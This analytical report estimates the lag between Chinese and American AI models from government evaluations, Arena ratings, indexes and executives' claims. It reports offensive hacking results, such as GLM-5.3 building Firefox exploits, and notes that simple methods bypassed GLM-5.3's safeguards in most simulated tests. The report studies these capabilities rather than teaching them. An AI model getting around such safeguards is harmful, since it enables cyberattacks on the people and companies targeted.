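Held-out test questions can still leak. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) warns that the 120 semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks carry some risk of this, because testers have sent them to models through companies' commercial services. CAISI ran V4 on its own servers, so DeepSeek learned nothing about the questions from this evaluation, but CAISI normally reaches the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services. Any leak from CAISI's testing is therefore more likely to help American developers, though there is no evidence that they have used such questions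 for training.

Another objection is that CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the answer. When NIST, which houses CAISI, published the September 2025 results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI has a political agenda. It also contrasts the widening gap in CAISI's chart with Artificial Analysis's index, where the gap stays roughly constant. Brand and Lambert cite Epoch AI's index, where the gap between open and closed models has mostly stayed at three to seven months since DeepSeek's R1.

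CAISI took several precautions against a biased result. It chose its benchmarks in advance, used DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond to check that V4 was running properly. It also published findings that favour V4, including that V4 was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs.

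Fixing a test suite in advance prevents testers from picking the tests to suit a result, but officials can still choose which evaluations to publish. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the results were held for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated. In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, asked the department about reports that CAISI had been blocked from publishing model assessments. CAISI had lost two directors since April. This doesn't show that the V4 scores are wrong, but it is a reason to be careful about trends drawn from the evaluations CAISI publishes. One remedy is to work jointly with another government, as CAISI did in July with Britain's AI Security Institute on the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber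 Capabilities* (2026).

Judging by another of its assessments, CAISI doesn't seem determined to find a large gap. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, rated GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, about as capable as GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, a lag of about six months. In hacking, GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.6, a lag of about four months.

At least part of the apparent drop in the gap, from eight months to six between April and June, may come from a change of tests, so these two reports don't establish that the gap shrank by that much. On the eight benchmarks that appear in both, GLM-5.2 averaged 77% and V4 75%, yet CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 and V4 with GPT-5. Between the reports, CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of V4's worst tests, and added ExploitBench, a new hacking test that V4 never took.

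## Why does the Stanford AI Index say the gap has effectively closed?

The AI Index, a yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), bases its US–China comparison on which chatbot people prefer. The preferences come from Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models' answers. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points on Arena, which means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. That is a small difference for everyday chat, but the votes are weak evidence about hacking or long programming jobs, where US government testers found much larger gaps.

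Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 1,503 points and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, from the Chinese company ByteDance, a score of 1,464. It concludes from this 2.7% American lead that the gap "has effectively closed". Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* had put the lead at 9.3% in January 2024 and 1.7% in February 2025, so the lead grew between the two editions.

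The growth in the American lead looks even larger in the 2026 edition, which lowers the February 2025 lead to 0.4%. The 2025 edition gave Google's best model a score of 1,385 and DeepSeek's 1,362. In the 2026 edition, OpenAI's o1 leads for the same month with 1,405, and DeepSeek's R1 has 1,400. The newer scores include "style control", an adjustment for the length and formatting of answers, which the 2025 edition doesn't mention. This adjustment probably explains at least part of the change.

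### How votes become a rating

A visitor to Arena types in any question, gets answers from two models labelled A and B, and votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The visitor learns the models' names only after voting (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a method for ranking players by their match results. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the same formula for the chance that A beats B as CAISI's, with the opponent's strength in place of the task's difficulty. Arena's software estimates the strengths that best fit all the votes together, so it can also use shared opponents to rank two models that have never been compared directly.

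Arena then scales its scores so that a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one, as on CAISI's scale. A 39-point lead means odds of 10^(39/400), or 1.25 to one, which is 56% of votes if a tie counts as half a win for each model. With style control on, that is the predicted share for two answers of similar length and formatting. CAISI's much larger gap of 460 points between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 describes the odds of solving a task rather than the odds of winning a reader's vote.

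| Date | Edition | American lead in points | Lead in percent | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2025 | at least 100 | 9.3% | at least 64% |
| February 2025 | 2025 | 23 | 1.7% | 53% |
| February 2025 | 2026 | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
| March 2026 | 2026 | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |

The first row is a minimum because both models scored above 1,100 that month, and 9.3% of 1,100 is about 100 points.

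Arena's records also give a rough lag in months. Dola-Seed was the only Chinese model among the 15 that Stanford HAI lists as highest rated. The oldest models above it on that list are Grok 4.1 Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists their additions to the leaderboard on 17 and 18 November 2025, and Dola-Seed's on 15 February 2026. Dola-Seed was about three months behind when it arrived, by the counting rule that gave Kimi K2.6 its shortest lag.

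American models still led in late 2026. On 22 November, the ten highest-rated models in Arena (2026) were all American. The first had 1,527 points and the tenth 1,501, so the best Chinese model trailed the leader by at least 26 points.

### Why 2.7% has no fixed meaning

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding the same number to every rating changes none of its predictions. Arena has to choose the overall level somehow. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, from the time when the site was called LMArena, describes fixing one old model, Mixtral-8x7B, at 1,114 points and placing all the others relative to it. With another choice, the same votes would have given a different percentage:

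| Points given to Mixtral | Opus 4.6 | Dola-Seed | Lead in percent | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 389 | 350 | 11.1% | 56% |
| 1,114 | 1,503 | 1,464 | 2.7% | 56% |
| 10,000 | 10,389 | 10,350 | 0.4% | 56% |

Arena itself doesn't always set its scores at the same level. In an example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the site's ranking software, Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first with 1,124 points. On the scale above, that would put it only ten points ahead of Mixtral, a much older and weaker model.

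A percentage lead also depends on which score it is divided by. Stanford HAI gives the March 2026 lead of closed models over open-weight ones as 3.3% in one place and 3.4% in another. The 49-point lead is 3.3% of the higher score and 3.4% of the lower one. That difference is trivial, but changing where the rating scale puts its zero can turn a 2.7% lead into an 11% one, so it is better to quote the lead in points or as a share of votes.

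A benchmark score of zero means that the model got nothing right, which isn't true of an Arena rating. Mixing the two has already caused confusion in the press. *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the gap fell to 2.7% from "17.5-31.6 percentage points in May 2023". The 17.5 and 31.6 match benchmark gaps that the Index's 2025 edition gives for the end of 2023, while May 2023 is where the Arena chart in the 2026 edition begins. The article therefore seems to have combined benchmark gaps from the 2025 edition with the start date and final value of the 2026 Arena chart.

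*China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg 2026, in Fortune) uses Arena scores throughout its comparison. In May 2023, GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. A 300-point lead corresponds to winning 85% of votes, so the fall to 56% is real and large. But the Chinese model at the start of Stanford HAI's chart is ChatGLM-6B, which has only about six billion parameters, so the early gap may partly reflect which Chinese models were on the site.

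### Tests with a ceiling

The benchmark gaps did shrink quickly, as the 2025 edition shows.

| Benchmark | American lead, end of 2023 | American lead, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 17.5 points | 0.3 points |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 13.5 points | 8.1 points |
| MATH (competition problems) | 24.3 points | 1.6 points |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 31.6 points | 3.7 points |

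Part of the narrowing is real catching up, but part may be saturation. No model can score above 100%, so once the leader is close to the top, a follower narrows the gap by continuing to improve. Suppose two models are always ten points apart on a capability scale like Epoch AI's, and both take a test with a slope of 0.2. When the weaker model's capability equals the test's difficulty, it scores 50% and the stronger one scores 88%. After both have gained 20 points of capability, they score 98.2% and 99.8%. The gap in scores has shrunk from 38 points to less than two, although the models are still ten points apart in capability.

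The US lead shrank least on MMMU, where the best model of 2024 scored 78.2%, leaving room for higher scores. The gap between two models can also be larger on a harder test. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were about 1% apart on MMLU and 9% apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version.

By early 2026, MMLU-Pro was nearing saturation too, with the top 15 models all scoring between 87% and 91.2%. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, scored 89.3%, while its GPT-5.2, released a year later, scored 87.4%. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 matched GPT-5 at 87.1%, but a tie on a test that can't reliably show one company's progress over a year is poor evidence that a Chinese developer has caught up.

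*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this point. The proof concerns two developers whose effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better chips and methods) grows exponentially, one faster than the other. If a score never falls as computing power grows and cannot exceed some maximum, the gap between the developers eventually shrinks to zero, because both scores approach the same limit. The gap may widen for a long time before it narrows. On a measure without a maximum, the gap vanishes only if the measure grows extremely slowly (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power).

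The same ability can often be measured either way. If every step of a task has to succeed, a model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps, while one that gets 99.5% right has an even chance of finishing 138. The models are half a percentage point apart in accuracy, but one can handle tasks twice as long. Fogelson and colleagues warn that the US–China gap could therefore shrink on one measure while it grows on a similar one. Which measure to use depends on what one cares about. If a model is dangerous once it can reliably carry out a particular attack, a follower that reaches that level is dangerous too, however far ahead the leader has moved.

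This theorem doesn't explain the small gap on Arena, because although a model's share of votes cannot exceed 100%, its rating has no maximum. The questions people ask can still create something like a ceiling. If both answers are correct and clear, voters have little reason to prefer one, and the models' ratings move closer together.

Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4's lead over Meta's Llama 2 depended heavily on the questions. They used 30 prompts per topic and another AI model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming simple games in Python, a lead of nearly 600 points on Arena's scale, but only 53% on film recommendations, a lead of about 23 points.

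### What voters can and cannot judge

Most Arena conversations are short. In the data that Chiang and colleagues collected up to January 2024, conversations averaged 1.3 turns and answers averaged 269 tokens, or a few paragraphs. Prompts have since become harder. In votes from mid-2025, LMArena classed 37% of prompts as hard and 26% as coding, but only 18% came from conversations with more than one turn. Later that year, only 5.5% of all prompts passed a stricter filter for expert-level questions.

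Arena's chat ratings hardly reflect long agentic tasks. A voter who reads two answers side by side doesn't find out whether a model could port a program over several hours or break into a server. CAISI found its large gaps on tasks of this kind, so a model could trail badly on them and still do well in the chat ratings. In June 2026, Arena opened a separate Agent Arena, which also uses signals such as how often people have to retry or correct a model.

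Voters also miss mistakes. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students re-judge samples of Arena votes, using search engines to check the facts. The students agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The researchers attributed most of that difference to voters making errors or overlooking false statements.

These mistakes made the stronger model's lead look smaller. Ordinary voters preferred GPT-4 Turbo to the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo in 76% of cases, while the two students preferred it in 83% and 89%. Converted to Arena points, its lead was 66 to 167 points larger with the students than with the voters. The samples were small and the models are old, so these numbers can't be applied to Opus 4.6 and Dola-Seed. But if today's voters miss errors in the same way, 39 points underestimates the gap in accuracy.

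Presentation also influences votes. When Arena first adjusted for length and formatting, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most frontier models. This adjustment, called style control, removes some of the effect, but probably not all of it.

Developers can also tune their models to Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which Stanford HAI cites, argues that companies gain from testing several private variants and from having more Arena data to train on. Arena replied that testing 50 variants adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage fades as new votes come in. Eleven points would be more than a quarter of the March 2026 gap, but American and Chinese developers can both do this, so it is unclear which side it favours.

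### The case for the Index

Stanford HAI acknowledges that the answers people prefer may not be the correct ones, and recommends Arena as a complement to other tests. It still has good reasons to use Arena. People bring their own questions, so developers can't just train on a fixed list of answers. Voters don't know which company or country a model comes from. And one purpose of a chatbot is to satisfy its user, which Chiang and colleagues call "the ultimate end-to-end metric".

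By that standard, "effectively closed" is a fair description of March 2026. Someone who put 20 questions to both models would expect to prefer Opus 4.6 about 11 times and Dola-Seed about nine, and might never notice that one was better. Z.ai's GLM-5, which anyone can download, was only ten points below Dola-Seed. When people can barely tell models apart, price and availability matter more to their choice, which helps Chinese developers compete for users worldwide. The Arena gap is therefore useful for judging competition over ordinary chatbots, but it is a poor guide to how long an American company could hold back a model with dangerous hacking skills before a Chinese model matched those skills.

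## Did Kimi K3 close the gap, and how large was it in late 2026?

Kimi K3 came within five to seven weeks of the best American models on one widely used index, but it didn't close the gap. On Epoch AI's broader index it was probably more than four months behind, and in hacking tests it fell far short of the best American models. Estimates from the second half of 2026 mostly put the best Chinese and open-weight models three to seven months behind.

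### "A matter of weeks"

Moonshot AI announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its results on 35 benchmarks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) counted how often K3 beat each of three recent American models.

| American model | Age when Moonshot announced K3 | Benchmarks on which K3 was ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49 days | 30 of 35 |
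| Claude Fable 5 | 37 days | 12 of 35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 days | 19 of 35 |

The first independent results were also strong. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Artificial Analysis gave K3 a score of 57 on its index, behind only Fable 5 (60) and GPT-5.6 Sol (59). On Arena, K3 ranked first in front-end coding (building the visible part of a website) and, according to Axios, above Opus 4.8 for text.

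Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that China had caught up. In a report quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, he rejected the "conventional wisdom" that China lagged by six to eight months and put the gap at "something approaching a matter of weeks".

The Artificial Analysis scores support him. K3 scored higher than Opus 4.8 and lower than Fable 5, so it was 37 to 49 days behind, depending on which of those models the count starts from.

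But Moonshot's 35 benchmarks are a poor basis for a claim about AI in general. Twelve test agentic tasks and another twelve test image understanding. In scaling01's breakdown, none tests hacking, biology or chemistry, and hardly any test difficult mathematics. Agentic tasks and short programming problems also make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, which scaling01 treats as a measure of everyday usefulness.

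Epoch AI had no ECI score for K3 at first, so scaling01 used the available results to estimate one of 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. The estimate falls between the scores of GPT-5.3-Codex, from early February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from early March, which puts the lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 still scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

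A model with K3's Artificial Analysis score would normally have an ECI of about 158.3, almost three points higher than K3's own estimated ECI. The 80% interval for that prediction runs from 154.5 to 162.0, so the shortfall could be chance. We would also expect it if Moonshot had concentrated on the kinds of tasks that earn points on the index.

Fedasiuk's "weeks" therefore fairly describes K3's lag in coding and everyday agentic work, but not in general ability. A developer that matches a rival's model may also still be unable to offer its own to many users. Moonshot soon stopped accepting new subscribers to save computing power for existing customers. In The Washington Post's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test*, Fedasiuk predicted that if Chinese models kept improving, the contest would be over deploying frontier AI rather than building it.

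### The joint hacking tests

A week after the announcement, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI published a preliminary assessment of K3's hacking ability. UK AISI and CAISI used two tests. One is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The other, ExploitBench, gives the model 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the scores of all three groups of models:

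| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the network attack (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks fully completed (of 41) | 0 | 0 | 20 |

K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench without completing any of the 41 tasks because the benchmark gives credit for intermediate stages. The American models completed almost half, and bad luck is very unlikely to explain the difference. Even a model that could complete 7% of such tasks would fail all 41 only about one time in 20.

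K3 finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The two most reliable American models finished it in six and seven of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone gives it access and tells it to.

The assessment has several limits. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, the institutes could run only some of their tests. K3's overall hacking score comes only from ExploitBench, whose tasks all involve the same piece of software, while the other models' scores draw on a wider range of tasks. The simulated network had no human defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the test is a poor guide to attacks on well-defended companies, though the conditions were the same for every model.

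The institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Someone who wanted to misuse the public versions would first have to get around those safeguards, whereas K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. For attackers, the practical gap between the models may therefore be smaller than the gap in their scores.

The joint assessment doesn't give the lag in months, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published the same month, puts it at four to seven months for two earlier Chinese models. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On the simulated network attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

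DeepSeek V4 Pro also lagged further on the longer task. It matched a model five months older on the short tasks, but on the network attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier in hacking even when it came out. So V4's lag on that test was more than seven months, outside AISI's headline range. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has few simulated networks. AISI also can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks hacking skill or loses its way in a long task.

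### A stronger Chinese hacking model

The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at programming. If Moonshot trained K3 largely on answers from Claude models, those answers would have contained little about hacking, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. Or Moonshot may not have made hacking a priority. Either way, K3's weakness was a poor guide to what other Chinese developers could do.

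By mid-August, Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's own figures, in which GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, it trailed only those two among the models Z.ai tested.

Outside testers have confirmed that GLM-5.3 is a large improvement, but not that it matches the best American models. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI rated it the most capable open-weight model at hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

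The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model, but it still trailed the leading models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

Epoch AI's cyber index allows a direct comparison with older American models. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) list these scores:

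| Model | Released or announced in 2026 | Cyber score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 157 |
| **GLM-5.3** | **August** | **160** |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | by October | 171 |

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) derives the lag in its title from these scores. Some scores rest on only a few tests, so the order of models a few points apart is uncertain.

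Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, describe GLM-5.3 as closer to the frontier than these scores might indicate. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April because it was the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. Fasano and colleagues find that GLM-5.3 can do this too, and that simple methods got around its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

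Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in showing that a free Chinese model is dangerous. But Epoch AI, which doesn't sell models, found something similar. Its *Open-weight models* lists a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each.

GLM-5.3 can therefore be five points behind Mythos Preview on the index and still have the ability that made Anthropic restrict Mythos Preview. Measured by that ability, the lag was about four months, from April to August. This measure is more useful than the index to a developer deciding how long it can keep a dangerous ability out of general circulation, because the developer needs to know when another model will have that ability, even if the other model is less reliable.

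### The estimates side by side

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits trends to METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete, and finds that open models are about 4.4 months behind. The table also includes Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced in October, and CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2.

| Estimate | What it compares | Measured on | Lag |
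|---|---|---|---|
| scaling01, July | Kimi K3 with American models | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| scaling01, July | Kimi K3 with American models | Estimated ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 with American models | General ability | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 with American models | Hacking | about 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
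| Mozilla, September | Open with closed models | Length of task | about 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September | Open with closed models | Judging furniture assembly from photos | about 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October | GLM-5.3 with closed models | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models | General benchmarks | 3.1 months |

The same model can match the frontier in one field and trail far behind in another. In July, K3 led in front-end coding and matched Fable 5 at writing efficient code for AI chips, but it was more than seven months behind on FrontierMath. Epoch AI also tested six models on 11 practical tasks from its staff's work, such as designing graphics and building data tools. Mantell and Stewart report that no model was reliably good enough, and that the open models struggled even on well-defined tasks.

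The field where Chinese models lag most seems to depend on the developer. In CAISI's assessment, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 lagged less in hacking than in general ability, while Moonshot's K3 was strong in general ability and weak in hacking. A combined estimate of the Chinese lag should therefore use the best Chinese model in each field, which in the summer of 2026 was Moonshot's in some fields and Z.ai's in others.

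The first two rows of the table describe the same model on the same day, but their lags differ by about three months because the indexes measure different things. Fitting trend lines lengthens both of K3's lags, to 2.9 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 6.1 months on the ECI.

The two estimates also measure the lag up to different dates. AISI compares release dates, so its lag for GLM-5.2 ends in June, when the model came out. Lee and Barry count back from October to when the closed models were at GLM-5.3's level, but GLM-5.3 had been public knowledge for two months by then. If they had counted back from mid-August, their scores would give a lag of four to five months instead of six to seven, well within AISI's range.

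Raschka's figure of 93 days has the same problem. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) treats it as the time Moonshot took to match an American model. But Raschka's figure for Amazon's Ergo is 177 days, and 177 days before 3 December is 9 June, the day Fable 5 came out. This suggests that Raschka counted back from 3 December and that K3.1 Pro matched a model released on 1 September. If so, K3.1 Pro was only 52 days behind when Moonshot announced it on 23 October.

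A gap can change a lot in a few weeks even if the Chinese model stays the same. When K3.1 Pro came out, it was three points behind Opus 5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index. American developers then released stronger models, and by early December EconoTimes put K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the top closed ones.

Scores from different dates may not be on the same scale. K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index in July but only 44 in the October comparison in *Aufholjagd* (Schock, 2026), because Artificial Analysis had moved to a new version of its index. Subtracting K3's July score from K3.1 Pro's October score therefore doesn't show how much Moonshot improved.

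### Is the gap narrowing or widening?

The lag in hacking has probably shortened since 2025. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for the two it tested in 2026. This is the best evidence on the trend because the same institute made both estimates. But it is fairly weak, since the ranges overlap and V4's result on the network attack doesn't fit the newer range. GLM-5.3 was 4 to 5 months behind when Z.ai announced it, which suggests that the shorter lag lasted at least until August.

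The evidence on general ability conflicts. Trend lines by scaling01 show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on the ECI. The ECI is the safer guide because the Artificial Analysis index has a ceiling of 100.

Mozilla's figures suggest that open models are catching up. The length of task they can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models, which can now complete tasks 1.74 times as long. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But scaling01 estimates that the frontier doubling time for programming tasks is about four months, and at that rate open models would hardly gain on closed ones. The forecast deserves little confidence because it depends so much on one estimated growth rate.

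Measured in ECI points, the American lead very likely grew in the autumn. Fable 5, from June, had an ECI of about 160. By October, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had reached 169, and by 11 November Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The frontier gained 14 points in about five months, as many as it had been gaining each year. A four-month lag amounted to less than five points at the old pace and amounts to about 11 at the new one.

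To keep the same lag in months, Chinese developers would have to speed up as much as the American developers did. In July, scaling01 projected that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview's estimated ECI of 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, with a 90% interval of about 9 to 14 months. The projected lag is about twice K3's lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months because Mythos Preview was such a large step forward. K3.1 Pro's strong results suggest that the forecast may overestimate the lag, but they come from indexes other than the ECI and aren't conclusive.

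The timing of releases also affects how close the two sides look. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that American companies often take months to release a finished model, and that Chinese developers use this time to improve their own. K3 came closest to American models on the Artificial Analysis index when, by scaling01's account, OpenAI and Anthropic were probably holding back stronger models. Part of the apparent narrowing in July may therefore reflect American caution about releases rather than faster Chinese progress.

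## What do company leaders claim, and what do they know that outside testers do not?

American company leaders and officials who put a number on China's lag usually say three to nine months, which is close to outside estimates. They seem to base these numbers on released models, which anyone can test. Company leaders also know how good their own unreleased models are, but they can't test Chinese companies' unreleased models, so even they don't know the full gap.

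### Who said what

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until 2026, has estimated the length of America's lead more often than most. He explained his first estimate on television soon after DeepSeek released R1. In Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*, he called R1 comparable to OpenAI's o1, which had come out about four months earlier, and concluded that America led by three to six months. Comparing the release dates of similar models in this way is roughly Epoch AI's method.

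He repeated the figure in a June 2025 speech that Alper covered for Reuters. The White House then clarified that he meant only AI models, and that Chinese AI chips were one to two years behind, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*. In January 2026 he put the lead at about six months, according to a podcast summary by Shortform (2026). By June he was saying "six to nine months", Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* reports.

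Tuquero (2026) collected several other claims in *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI*, a PolitiFact fact-check that rated Trump's own claim half true. The table adds later claims and the answer each speaker had reason to prefer.

| Date | Speaker | Claimed gap | What the claim compares | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | David Sacks, White House | 3 to 6 months | R1 and o1 | Small gap: opposed strict AI rules |
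| May 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "not a huge amount of time" | American and Chinese AI | Small gap: wanted more infrastructure and light regulation |
| June 2025 | David Sacks | 3 to 6 months | Models, not chips | Small gap: as above |
| September 2025 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | "nanoseconds" | The two countries | Small gap: wanted to sell more chips to China |
| January 2026 | Donald Trump | "by a lot" | The two countries | Large gap: credit for his policies |
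| January 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 6 months | Models | Unclear |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek | 3 to 6 months | V4's reasoning and the best American models | Small gap: promoted its own model |
| June 2026 | David Sacks | 6 to 9 months | The two countries | Small gap: opposed a strict AI regulator |
| July 2026 | Greg Brockman, OpenAI | Perhaps 4 months | Model development | Large gap: OpenAI wanted customers and investors |
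| September 2026 | Howard Lutnick, Commerce Secretary | No number; China "can't be in the lead" | Chinese open-weight and American models | Large gap: credit for the government's approach |
| October 2026 | Sam Altman | No number; OpenAI far ahead | Unreleased models | Large gap: as for Brockman |

Sacks's figure rose, but his advice stayed the same. In June 2025 he warned that too much regulation could damage American innovation. A year later, he said that an "FDA for AI", a regulator like the one that approves medicines, could make America lose the race because "every month counts".

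Lutnick favors a similar policy but is more confident that the American lead will last. In Axios' *Lutnick's G20 summit flex* (2026), he compares Chinese open-weight models to a student who cannot overtake the teacher, because they learn from American models. Asked whether the government would regulate AI releases more heavily, he answered, "No, the opposite." His claim is too strong for individual skills, since the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked first in Arena's front-end coding comparison in July.

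A company leader's claim can be accurate even if it serves the company, but it is more credible if it goes against the company's interest. Brockman, OpenAI's president, had little to gain from calling K3 a good model and mentioning the four-month figure while OpenAI was trying to increase revenue before a stock-market listing. But according to iFeng's *OpenAI总裁首次评价Kimi K3，还提到了中美模型差距* (2026), he was repeating estimates he had seen, and he added that OpenAI still had a huge advantage over competitors from its early investment in computing and its years of research. DeepSeek also had little to gain from admitting that V4 was behind.

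Some numbers that sound like estimates are only illustrations. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a hypothetical American lead ("Let's say we're two years ahead") to explain how a country could use part of a lead for safety work.

### How well the claims have held up

Most of the numbers were close to at least one outside measurement from about the same time.

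| Claim | Outside measurements |
|---|---|
| Sacks, early 2025: 3 to 6 months | R1: just over 4 months after o1-mini came out, but only about 1 month after American models passed R1's score |
| Hassabis, January 2026: 6 months | Epoch AI's rule: 8 months in December 2025, or about 6 with a slightly larger tolerance |
| DeepSeek, April 2026: 3 to 6 months | CAISI: about 8 months for V4 |
| Sacks, June 2026: 6 to 9 months | CAISI: about 8 months for V4 and 6 for GLM-5.2 |
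| Brockman, July 2026: perhaps 4 months | scaling01: 4.4 to 5.3 months for K3 on the ECI, but 1.2 to 1.6 on the Artificial Analysis index |

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measurements differ so much that a leader could have named almost any figure from one to eight months and found some support for it. The leaders also read the published estimates, so a match doesn't show that they have better information. Huang's "nanoseconds" fits none of the measurements and was presumably a figure of speech.

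Sacks's first estimate also depended on which version of o1 he meant. The version from four months earlier was a preview. R1 had caught up with that preview, but it scored lower than the full o1 on Epoch AI's index.

Claims that China was too far behind to matter have proved less accurate. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects several. Connor Leahy, who campaigns for AI safety, said on a podcast that there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries". Another writer said China had neither the resources nor the interest to compete with America in building artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human-level general ability.

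Chinese developers were far behind when Leahy made his remark, about two years before the post. They took 14 months to surpass GPT-4. But their lag in 2023 was poor evidence that they would stay far behind, and R1 appeared in January 2025. Leahy replied that the post had picked one line from an old podcast and that the situation had since become worse.

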